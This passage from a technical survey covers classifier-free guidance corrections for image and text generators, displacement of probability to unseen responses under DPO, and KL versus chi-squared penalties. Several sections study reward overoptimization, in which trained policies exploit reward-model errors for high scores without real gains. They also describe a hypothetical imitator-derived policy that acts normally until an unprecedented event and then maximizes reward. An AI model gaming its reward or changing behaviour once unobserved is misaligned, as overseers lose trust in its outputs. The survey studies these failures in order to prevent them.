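| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 32.80 | 45.35 | 34.61 | 33.86 |

Both corrections undo much of the damage at a scale of 15. For three of the four models, though, the better correction at 15 still scored worse than ordinary guidance at 5. The stronger guidance did slightly improve the match with the prompt. For Stable Diffusion 3, the match score rose from 16.48 with ordinary guidance at 5 to 17.28 with the low-frequency method at 15.

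The FID values for Stable Diffusion XL are about four times those Sadat and colleagues measured at the same scale, so the two tables aren't comparable. Song and Lai ran every model for only 20 steps, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

### Guiding with a weaker version of the same model

The methods so far keep the density ratio but restrict its use, while autoguidance replaces the denominator. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that ordinary guidance improves image quality largely by accident. The unconditional model has the harder task of covering every class, so it fits the data less closely and spreads its probability more widely. The ratio therefore falls with distance from real images, and its gradient points back toward them, as in the Gaussian example with s² = 4. Following this gradient also favors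 images typical of the label, which reduces variety.

Autoguidance keeps the first effect and avoids the second by giving both models the same label. The denominator is a smaller, less trained version of the main model. Both models learn the same distribution, so the ratio mostly reflects the weaker model's greater spread and larger errors. The table gives each method's best FID on ImageNet, with the guidance scale in parentheses.

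| Method | EDM2-S | EDM2-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Ordinary guidance | 2.23 (1.4) | 1.81 (1.2) |
| Interval guidance | 1.68 (2.1) | 1.40 (2.0) |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 (2.1) | 1.25 (2.05) |

For EDM2-S, the weaker model received one-sixteenth as much training as the main model and added 3.6% to the training compute. Undertraining the weaker model mattered more than making it smaller. A full-sized but undertrained model gave an FID of 1.51, while a small but fully trained one gave 2.13. Autoguidance also works without labels, lowering FID from 11.67 to 3.86 in that setting.

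The weaker model, or guide, must have the same kind of faults as the main one. Karras and colleagues tested this by deliberately damaging a good model, in some cases with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. With 5% dropout in the main model and 10% in the guide, autoguidance improved FID from 4.98 to 2.55, as good as the undamaged model. When the main model had dropout and the guide had extra noise in its input, guidance didn't help. A denominator with unrelated errors adds noise to the ratio, much as an amateur from a different model family does in contrastive decoding.

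Companies seldom release early, weaker versions of their large generators, which limits the use of autoguidance. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) proposes making the weak model by turning on dropout in the main one. Karras and colleagues had found that deliberately damaged copies of an ordinary model did not work as guides, so the proposal depends on whether dropout exaggerates the faults the model already has.

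These results support the lesson of the Gaussian example only for weak guidance, since the best scales for autoguidance were all below 3. Pfrommer and colleagues think their model also covers autoguidance, and in that model the crude denominator is narrow and pushes clusters outward. A weak model may be wide for some image features and narrow for others, so a denominator that is safe in most directions could still allow drift in a few.

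### Comparisons from 2026

Several studies in 2026 tested the corrections on newer models. *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models* (Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin, 2026) compared ordinary guidance with eight alternatives on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base. Four of the alternatives change the guidance step, as APG does. The other four disturb the network's attention to produce a weaker prediction, then guide away from it.

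GenEval tests whether images contain the right objects in the right colors, numbers and places. Ordinary guidance raised the score from 0.367 to 0.655 on Stable Diffusion and from 0.346 to 0.786 on FLUX.2. APG reached 0.671 and 0.792, but its gains over ordinary guidance were too small to distinguish from chance. Self-attention guidance, one of the attention methods, scored 0.715 on Stable Diffusion but fell below ordinary guidance on FLUX.2. No alternative was consistently better across the tests.

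This comparison provides little evidence about how the methods behave under strong optimization pressure, because Sergievskii and colleagues chose one setting per method by eye and rejected settings that caused visible oversaturation or collapse. They used higher scales for APG than for ordinary guidance, 7 versus 4 on Stable Diffusion and 10 versus 7 on FLUX.2. This is consistent with the claim that APG tolerates stronger guidance, but the higher scales brought no clear benefit on these tests.

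Studies that vary the guidance scale find larger differences between APG and ordinary guidance. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 at scales from 3 to 9 and reports that APG avoided the increases in FID and saturation that ordinary guidance produced at high scales. APG had the best FID at 5 and 7, while the paper's own method did better at 3 and 9. *CACFG* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also found that APG had the lowest saturation at every scale it tested. But in *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance* (2026), recall on ImageNet fell sharply for both APG and ordinary guidance as the scale rose. APG therefore limits saturation more reliably than it preserves variety.

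The newest of these comparisons, by Metzer and colleagues in November 2026, uses the models' own probabilities instead of an outside quality score. At the same KL divergence, APG achieved more alignment than ordinary guidance on two FLUX.2 models, but about the same on older, simpler ones. Metzer and colleagues also show that guidance reduces variety more for some prompts than for others. At a scale of 6.25, a recommended setting for the smaller FLUX.2 model, its pictures of corgis in space all had the same pose on a bicycle in front of a galaxy, while its pictures of houses still showed different buildings at a scale of 13.

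### Guidance for text

Language models can also use guidance, with the same logit formula as contrastive decoding. The numerator is the model's probability for a token given the prompt, and the denominator is the same model's probability without the prompt. This favors tokens that the prompt makes more likely over tokens that would follow the text anyway. Pfrommer and colleagues cite Sanchez and colleagues (2023) among the reports that this kind of guidance improves generators other than diffusion models.

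With no noise levels involved, the softmax draws each token exactly from its tilted distribution, but the resulting text may not follow the tilted distribution over whole texts. For example, suppose the first word is A or B, each with probability 0.5 with or without the prompt. After A, the prompt makes no difference. After B, it raises the probability of one continuation from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowers the other from 0.7 to 0.1. At w = 1, the tilted distribution over two-word texts starts with B 73% of the time, because one of B's continuations has a high ratio. Token-by-token guidance chooses B only 50% of the time, because it scores the first word using only that word's probabilities.

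Masked discrete diffusion, another kind of text generator, starts with all tokens hidden and fills them in over many steps. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) compares guided samples with the tilted distribution in a small example where both are known. The two differ for every w above zero. The effect is small at w = 1, but at w = 15 the samples are close to the limit for infinitely strong guidance.

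The guidance formula for text has no plausibility mask, but a program can add one, as O'Brien and Lewis did for contrastive decoding. When w is low, the text may stay readable without a mask, as it did in Goodfire's experiments.

An ordinary filter applied after guidance can keep implausible tokens that a plausibility constraint would remove. In the three-token example about the capital of France, amplification with w = 5 gives "teapot" a probability of 96%. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 would then keep "teapot" and discard "Paris". A plausibility threshold of 0.1, applied to the probabilities before guidance, removes "teapot" at any w.

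## How direct preference optimization moves probability to unseen outputs

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) depends only on the gap between the log ratios of two responses, one that people chose and one that they rejected. Training can therefore widen the gap while making both responses less probable. The probability they lose goes to responses that appear in no training pair.

### From the KL penalty to the DPO loss

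DPO's goal is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. 

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof that the best policy is the reweighted reference described earlier, here called the target:

target(y) = reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) over all possible responses y. Solving for the reward gives the implicit reward plus a constant:

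reward(y) = β × log [target(y)/reference(y)] + β log Z

Substituting this into the goal turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(policy‖target)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero if the policy equals the target and negative otherwise, so the target is the best policy.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. DPO removes it by comparing two responses. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, assumes that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Both rewards include the same β log Z, so it cancels. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the remaining probability:

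loss = −log σ(β × [log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected])

Each training step pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The strength of both pushes is β × σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen), so it is greatest for pairs the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

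The KL penalty in the original goal covers everything the policy might write, but the loss includes only two responses. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker goal, whose penalty covers only the responses in the training data. That penalty is smallest when the policy gives each of these responses 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. If some unseen response has a reward at least as high as those of the training responses, the best policy under the weaker goal never gives a training response more than 1/e of its reference probability.

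### One loss, many policies

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen and the rejected response a probability of 0.10 each, and β is 0.1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference. The table shows three policies that training could produce.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | All unseen responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 | 0.489 |
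| Chosen unchanged | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |
| Chosen rises | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.489 |

In all three cases, the chosen response is 100 times as probable as the rejected one. Since β × log 100 is 0.46 and σ(0.46) is 0.613, the loss is −log 0.613, or 0.489, whether the chosen response has doubled in probability or halved.

The loss also doesn't depend on which unseen responses gain probability. In the "both fall" policy, their total probability rises by about 0.15. If each response's gain is proportional to its reference probability, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.13. If the whole gain goes to one string of gibberish with a reference probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence is 2.8. The KL penalty in the original objective would be about 20 times as large in the second case, but the DPO loss is 0.489 in both.

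Training continues past a loss of 0.489 because the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. For the loss to reach 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one would have to grow by a factor of about 6 billion. The chosen response can become at most ten times as probable as it was, so nearly all of that growth would have to come from lowering the rejected response's probability.

Contradictory data can make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who rank the same two responses in opposite orders. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability, any policy that also gives them equal probability minimizes the loss. That includes a policy that gives them 50% each and one that gives almost all the probability to a third response.

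### Why the chosen response loses probability

The chosen response's probability can fall during training, even though each step pushes it up. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses.

A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of two vectors, one for the token and one for the text so far. In an invented example, the token vectors are (2, 0) for "No", (2.5, 1) for "Never" and (−2, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of the difference between their token vectors, which is (−0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the text vector changes the logit of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −2.25 and of "Yes" by +1. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely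 relative to both. This happens because most of what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels in the difference, and the remainder happens to point toward "Yes". Training also changes the token vectors, which offsets some of this effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They sum the model's text vectors over all positions in each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum.

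To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a set, the more the probability of the chosen responses fell, though it rose in sets with low scores. Pal and colleagues had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as an indicator in *Smaug* (2024), but it didn't predict the fall.

The lost probability may also go to responses that were already likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls this squeezing. The model's most confident outputs gain probability, while the chosen and rejected responses both lose it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to overly large updates from rejected responses that are already easy to reject.

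### Experiments on likelihood displacement

In 2024, several teams, including Pal and colleagues, reported that DPO often lowers the probability of chosen responses. Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simple setting, training on one prompt at a time with one-token responses. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The table shows the chosen token's starting probability and its lowest probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

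| Model | Trained preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none reported |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the fall was harmless. When the two tokens were similar in meaning, the probability often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

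The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had each of two chat models write two responses to each harmful request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of pairs both responses were refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even though the training aimed only to make the models refuse.

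A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a problem. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, so those responses resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that their average log ratio is therefore roughly −KL(reference‖policy), which can't be positive. Almost any change to the policy thus makes the chosen responses less probable on average. In their experiments, output quality first improved as these probabilities fell, then declined.

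*AIPO* (2024) also reports better performance from a DPO variant that lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. Shi, Land and Locatelli (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that slightly lower probabilities for the training responses tend to make outputs more varied and help the model generalize. They propose two warning signs that this has gone too far: a fall in entropy among the top k tokens and a fall in those tokens' combined probability.

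### Overoptimization during training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how DPO's results change with optimization pressure. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and saving several versions of each model during a single pass through the data. They used GPT-4 to judge how often a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

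The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference increased. With a small β, most models peaked a quarter of the way through the epoch. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much larger KL divergences and got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more robust.

The results fit the curve that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found for reinforcement learning:

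quality = d × (a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. The similarity is notable because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate.

Pipano and colleagues, who developed SquaredPO, confirmed the decline in 2026 with a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained it on the same kind of data for four epochs at a very low β of 0.01.

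| Epochs | DPO win rate against starting model | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three epochs, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

SquaredPO divides β by each response's density ratio, so the effective β for a response grows as its probability falls. In the earlier example, cutting the rejected response's probability to a tenth while leaving the chosen response's probability unchanged lowers the SquaredPO loss to 0.095. Reaching a similar loss under DPO took a 6-billion-fold change in the odds. Continuing to lower the probability of rejected responses therefore reduces the loss much less under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the decline in this experiment, but its win rate never rose more than about a percentage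 point above 50%, so training improved the model little.

### Unseen responses under DPO and PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compare DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used with a separate reward model. They prove that any policy that exactly solves the PPO problem also minimizes the DPO loss, but that the reverse isn't true. In their counterexample, the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each and a third a probability of 0. A policy that gives the same responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but it can't be the best policy under a KL penalty because it produces a response that the reference never does.

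No real language model gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so Xu and colleagues also ran a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low. PPO samples responses from the policy as it trains, so the KL penalty applies to any response the policy has started to produce.

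They then trained Llama-2-7B on pairs labeled for safety and helpfulness. The table gives the share of safe responses and a helpfulness score, where higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO repeated four times on fresh responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
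| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning on the safe responses before DPO made them more probable under the reference model, which alone added 16 points to the safety rate. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised the rate to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8%, though helpfulness fell. The gains from removing these pairs agree with Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause the most displacement.

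The most severe failure was in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from a dataset. The share of problems solved fell from 15.2% to zero, and the model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. Training with PPO instead raised the share to 22.4%.

PPO's advantage depended on careful tuning. With a small batch size and none of the three improvements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO lowered the score on introductory programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With the improvements, PPO raised it to 44.4%. DPO worked reasonably well on ordinary conversation, where GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%.

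### Changing the loss

Researchers have tried to anchor DPO by adding terms to its loss or by replacing it. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a likelihood term, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability:

loss = DPO loss − α × log policy(chosen) / length of chosen

This α is a weight and has nothing to do with the plausibility threshold.

DPO-Positive, the method of Pal and colleagues, subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

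λ × max(0, log [reference(chosen)/policy(chosen)])

The penalty is zero unless the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference. Its strength is λ.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, gives the gap between the two log ratios a fixed target:

loss = (log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected − 1/(2β))²

The next table shows these losses for the policies from the earlier example, assuming a chosen response of 20 tokens, β = 0.1, α = 1 and λ = 10.

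| Policy | DPO | With likelihood term | DPO-Positive | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.693 | 0.808 | 0.693 | 25 |
| Both fall | 0.489 | 0.639 | 0.816 | 0.16 |
| Chosen unchanged | 0.489 | 0.604 | 0.489 | 0.16 |
| Chosen rises | 0.489 | 0.570 | 0.489 | 0.16 |

The likelihood term favors the policy in which the chosen response's probability rises. That probability can still fall, though, because the "both fall" policy has a lower loss than the starting point. The term is also weaker for long responses. Halving the chosen response's probability adds 0.035 to the loss for a 20-token response and 0.007 for a 100-token response.

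DPO-Positive scores the "both fall" policy worse than no training, at least with this λ. It scores the last two policies equally, so all the probability that the rejected response loses can still go to unseen responses. Neither anchor controls which unseen responses gain probability or directly protects good responses that are missing from the data.

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), chosen responses late in training had an average log-probability of −126 with a likelihood term and −166 without it. Rejected responses averaged −222 with the term and −350 without it. The term kept chosen responses more probable but reduced the gap between chosen and rejected responses from 184 to 96. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, a likelihood term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores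 raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did.

Likelihood terms were still in use in 2026. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that DPO with a likelihood term outperformed plain DPO in its setting. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this kind.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the likelihood term. Its method trains the policy against an adversary, which chooses a reward function that fits the preference data reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible. The policy then gains nothing from responses whose reward is high only because the data contain little information about them. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the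 data distribution* (2026), this guarantees that the trained policy competes with any policy that the data cover well enough. Huang and colleagues prove that a likelihood term can still fail, as the next section explains. The 2026 paper proposes training several small DPO policies on separate parts of the data and combining them into a pessimistic ensemble.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to the loss for making one unseen response probable, the reference model's greedy answer. The loss still leaves out all other unseen responses. The paper abbreviates its method as DPOP, which other papers use for DPO-Positive.

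### What a fixed target controls

IPO addresses a different weakness of DPO. Most pairs have only one label, so the chosen response wins every recorded comparison even if many people would prefer the other one. The Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy under DPO gives the rejected response zero probability, however large β is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with two responses to which the reference model assigns equal probability, one of which always wins. DPO's solution gives the winner a probability of 1 for every β. IPO's solution gives it a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, so β still controls how far the solution moves from the reference.

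With more than two responses, a target for the gap isn't enough to determine the policy. All three trained policies in the table have the same IPO loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that if there are three responses and the data cover only two, every policy with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

A fixed target can also leave the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference model's log ratio of rejected to chosen probability is larger than the target. At β = 0.1 the target is 5. If the rejected response starts out about 3,000 times as probable as the chosen one (a log ratio of 8), it is still about 20 times as probable (a log ratio of 3) once the policy reaches the target.

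In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, IPO usually stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did at the same β, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimization. But in a small simulation where they trained a network on a single preference between two paths through a tree, IPO also moved probability to unseen sequences.

### Fresh on-policy data

On-policy data are responses sampled from the model being trained or a recent version of it. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and the repeated DPO of Xu and colleagues both sample new responses in each round, label them, and use the latest model as the next reference. An unseen response that has gained probability can then appear in the next round's data, and training can lower its probability again if it is labeled as the worse response. If gibberish has a probability of 15%, at least one of two samples will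 contain it 28% of the time. If its probability is one in 10,000, that chance is only 0.02%, so this correction works mainly on frequent errors.

New data are important because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues, DPO has no mechanism for deliberately raising the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. The paper's theorem states that such a response's probability won't change. This can't be true of every unseen response when the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, because the probabilities of all responses must still sum to one.

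*P²-DPO* (2026) calls a response on-policy if its probability under the reference model is above a small threshold, so the term means nearly the same as "on-distribution". It argues that DPO learns almost nothing from chosen responses below the threshold, because their log ratios become infinite and the updates vanish. However, the policy and the reference are identical at the start of training, so the log ratio is zero for any response. The problem can arise only after the policy has made such a response much more probable.

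Sampling responses from the model doesn't guarantee useful pairs. Razin and colleagues' safety data were sampled this way, yet refusals fell sharply because most pairs contained two similar responses. Collecting more comparisons may not help either. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which DPO can learn the wrong preferences even with unlimited data, depending on how often each pair appears.

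Accurate labels may not prevent DPO from making a model worse. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs from Code Llama 34B for each programming problem and labeled them by running tests. When none of the five was correct, they used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The labels were nearly perfect, but repeated DPO lowered the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 34.2%.

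## What KL and chi-squared penalties allow

The DPO loss leaves out the penalty on unseen responses, but enforcing the full KL penalty would solve only part of the problem. A policy can make a few outputs millions of times more probable with only a small increase in KL divergence, while the same change would make a chi-squared penalty enormous.

### What a small KL divergence permits

In the earlier gibberish example, the policy raised a string's probability from one in a billion under the reference to one in a thousand. If the policy raises it to 1% instead, and scales down all other probabilities equally, then

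KL = 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151

average density ratio = 0.01 × 10⁷ + 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 100,000

The chi-squared divergence for this change is about 50,000. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.015, so the change raises the penalized objective if the reward model scores the string more than 1.5 points above the average output. Under a chi-squared penalty with the same β, the string would have to score more than 500,000 points above average.

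The best policy under the KL penalty changes sharply with the size of the error. If all other outputs have the same reward, a reward advantage of 1 raises the string's probability to only 0.002%, but an advantage of 2 raises it to 33%, and 2.5 raises it to 99%.

A KL penalty also gives no protection when a good and a bad output are equally probable under the reference. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that the two outputs' relative probability under the best policy then depends only on their estimated rewards. At β = 0.1, if the bad output's estimated reward is half a point higher, it becomes 148 times as probable as the good one.

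### Heavy-tailed reward errors

If reward errors can be large enough, even a very strict KL limit does not cap the average reward a policy can reach. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. If the reference model's outputs have heavy-tailed rewards with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

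The proof works by raising the total probability of all outputs with reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those outputs then contribute at least c to the average reward. The table shows this for c = 10 when the reference model's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³.

| t | Reference share above t | New share | KL | Average density ratio | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
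| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 10⁵ | 15 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10⁷ | 15 |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10⁹ | 15 |

The KL divergence shrinks toward zero while the gain stays the same, and a larger c gives a larger gain. The average density ratio grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

The gain may not reflect real improvement. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility isn't, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference model can earn an enormous reward while having hardly more true utility than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their theorem applies to language models whenever the reward depends only on the finished text, and it doesn't require the error to be independent of true utility.

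It shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, with a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit, reward and KL would both grow without bound, in which case true utility might also rise. They also prove that true utility grows without limit as β approaches zero if utility and error are independent and light-tailed and utility has no upper limit.

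It matters a great deal whether the reward model's errors are independent of true utility. Suppose true utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exact for outputs with a utility above 1 or below −1. For the mediocre outputs in between, its errors are light-tailed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Nearly every output with a reward above 6 is then a mediocre one with a large error, because only one output in a billion has a true utility above 6.

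Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. Its rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. An adversarial search for high-reward texts found one with a reward of only 2.2 and a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the Llama model. Producing that text 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. KL does penalize long gibberish, since each improbable token adds to the divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out worse cases.

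If a reward has finite variance under the reference, limiting chi-squared divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the rise is at most σ√(2χ²), where σ is the standard deviation of rewards under the reference. In the 1/t³ example, σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared limit of 0.15 allows a gain of at most 0.47, while a KL limit of 0.15 allows a gain of any size.

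*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose second-order member equals log(1 + 2χ²). Limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite even when its tail is as heavy as e^(−√t), whereas limiting KL does not. The theory doesn't cover power laws such as 1/t³. In the paper's experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced reward inflation and kept the estimated reward closer to the true one than KL did.

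### When the reference is only an imitation

Engineers usually want a policy to stay close to trusted human behavior, but they can only penalize its distance from a model trained to imitate that behavior. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the human behavior. Suppose people never take some harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because its training data don't rule it out. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the human behavior.

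Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people behave as usual until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximizes the reward. Past data can't count against it, because the event has never happened. If this hypothesis takes 20 more bits of code than the ordinary one, its weight is at least about one millionth of the ordinary one's. A policy that behaves as this hypothesis predicts for the rest of its life then has a KL from the imitator of at most about 14. More training data doesn't change this figure, though it leaves fewer simple events that are still unprecedented.

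Real language models only loosely resemble this imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also trained a policy with a KL penalty toward Mixtral-8x7B. They found that the policy exploited the base model's tendency to leave some probability on simple behaviors, and they describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose keeping the penalty but replacing the reference model with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. No practical version of that imitator existed when they wrote.

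### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues keep the KL penalty and add a chi-squared penalty of the same strength, so the goal is to maximize

average reward − β × (χ² + KL)

The best policy for this goal satisfies

reward(y) = β × [z + log z] + constant, where z = policy(y)/reference(y)

As in DPO, the constant cancels when two responses are compared. The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), therefore uses the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. It also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards at twice the maximum reward.

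The first term, z, dominates when a response has become much more probable, and log z dominates when it has become much less probable. The logarithm is included because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. Huang and colleagues' guarantees hold for any positive weight on the KL part, however small.

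If rewards lie between 0 and R, the formula limits how much any response's probability can rise. Probabilities add up to one, so at least one response has a ratio z of 1 or less, and its z + log z is at most 1. The value of z + log z differs between responses by at most R/β, so it is at most 1 + R/β for every response. If a response has gained probability, log z is positive, so z is also at most 1 + R/β. With the KL penalty alone, the same argument gives a limit of exp(R/β). The table shows both limits for R = 1.

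| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

With the mixed penalty and β = 0.01, a string that has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model has a probability below about one in ten million under the policy, however wrong its estimated reward is. With the KL penalty alone, the policy could produce that string almost every time.

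### Coverage and pessimism

A dataset covers a policy well if it contains plenty of responses like those the policy would give. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by C, the average density ratio over the policy's own samples, which equals 1 + 2χ². A lower C means better coverage. If a policy always gives the same response, C is 2 when that response has a reference probability of 1 in 2, and 20 when it is 1 in 20.

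This number determines how far a reward estimate can be trusted. A reward model learns from samples of the reference model, so its errors are small for typical samples. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error under the policy ≤ √C × typical error under the reference

where the typical error is the root mean square. If it is 0.1, a policy with C = 4 has an average error of at most 0.2. For the policy that produces the one-in-a-billion string 1% of the time, the limit is about 32. An error of about 3,160 on the string alone would reach that limit, even though the string is so rare that the typical error would still be 0.1. The policy's KL of 0.15 gives no hint of this.

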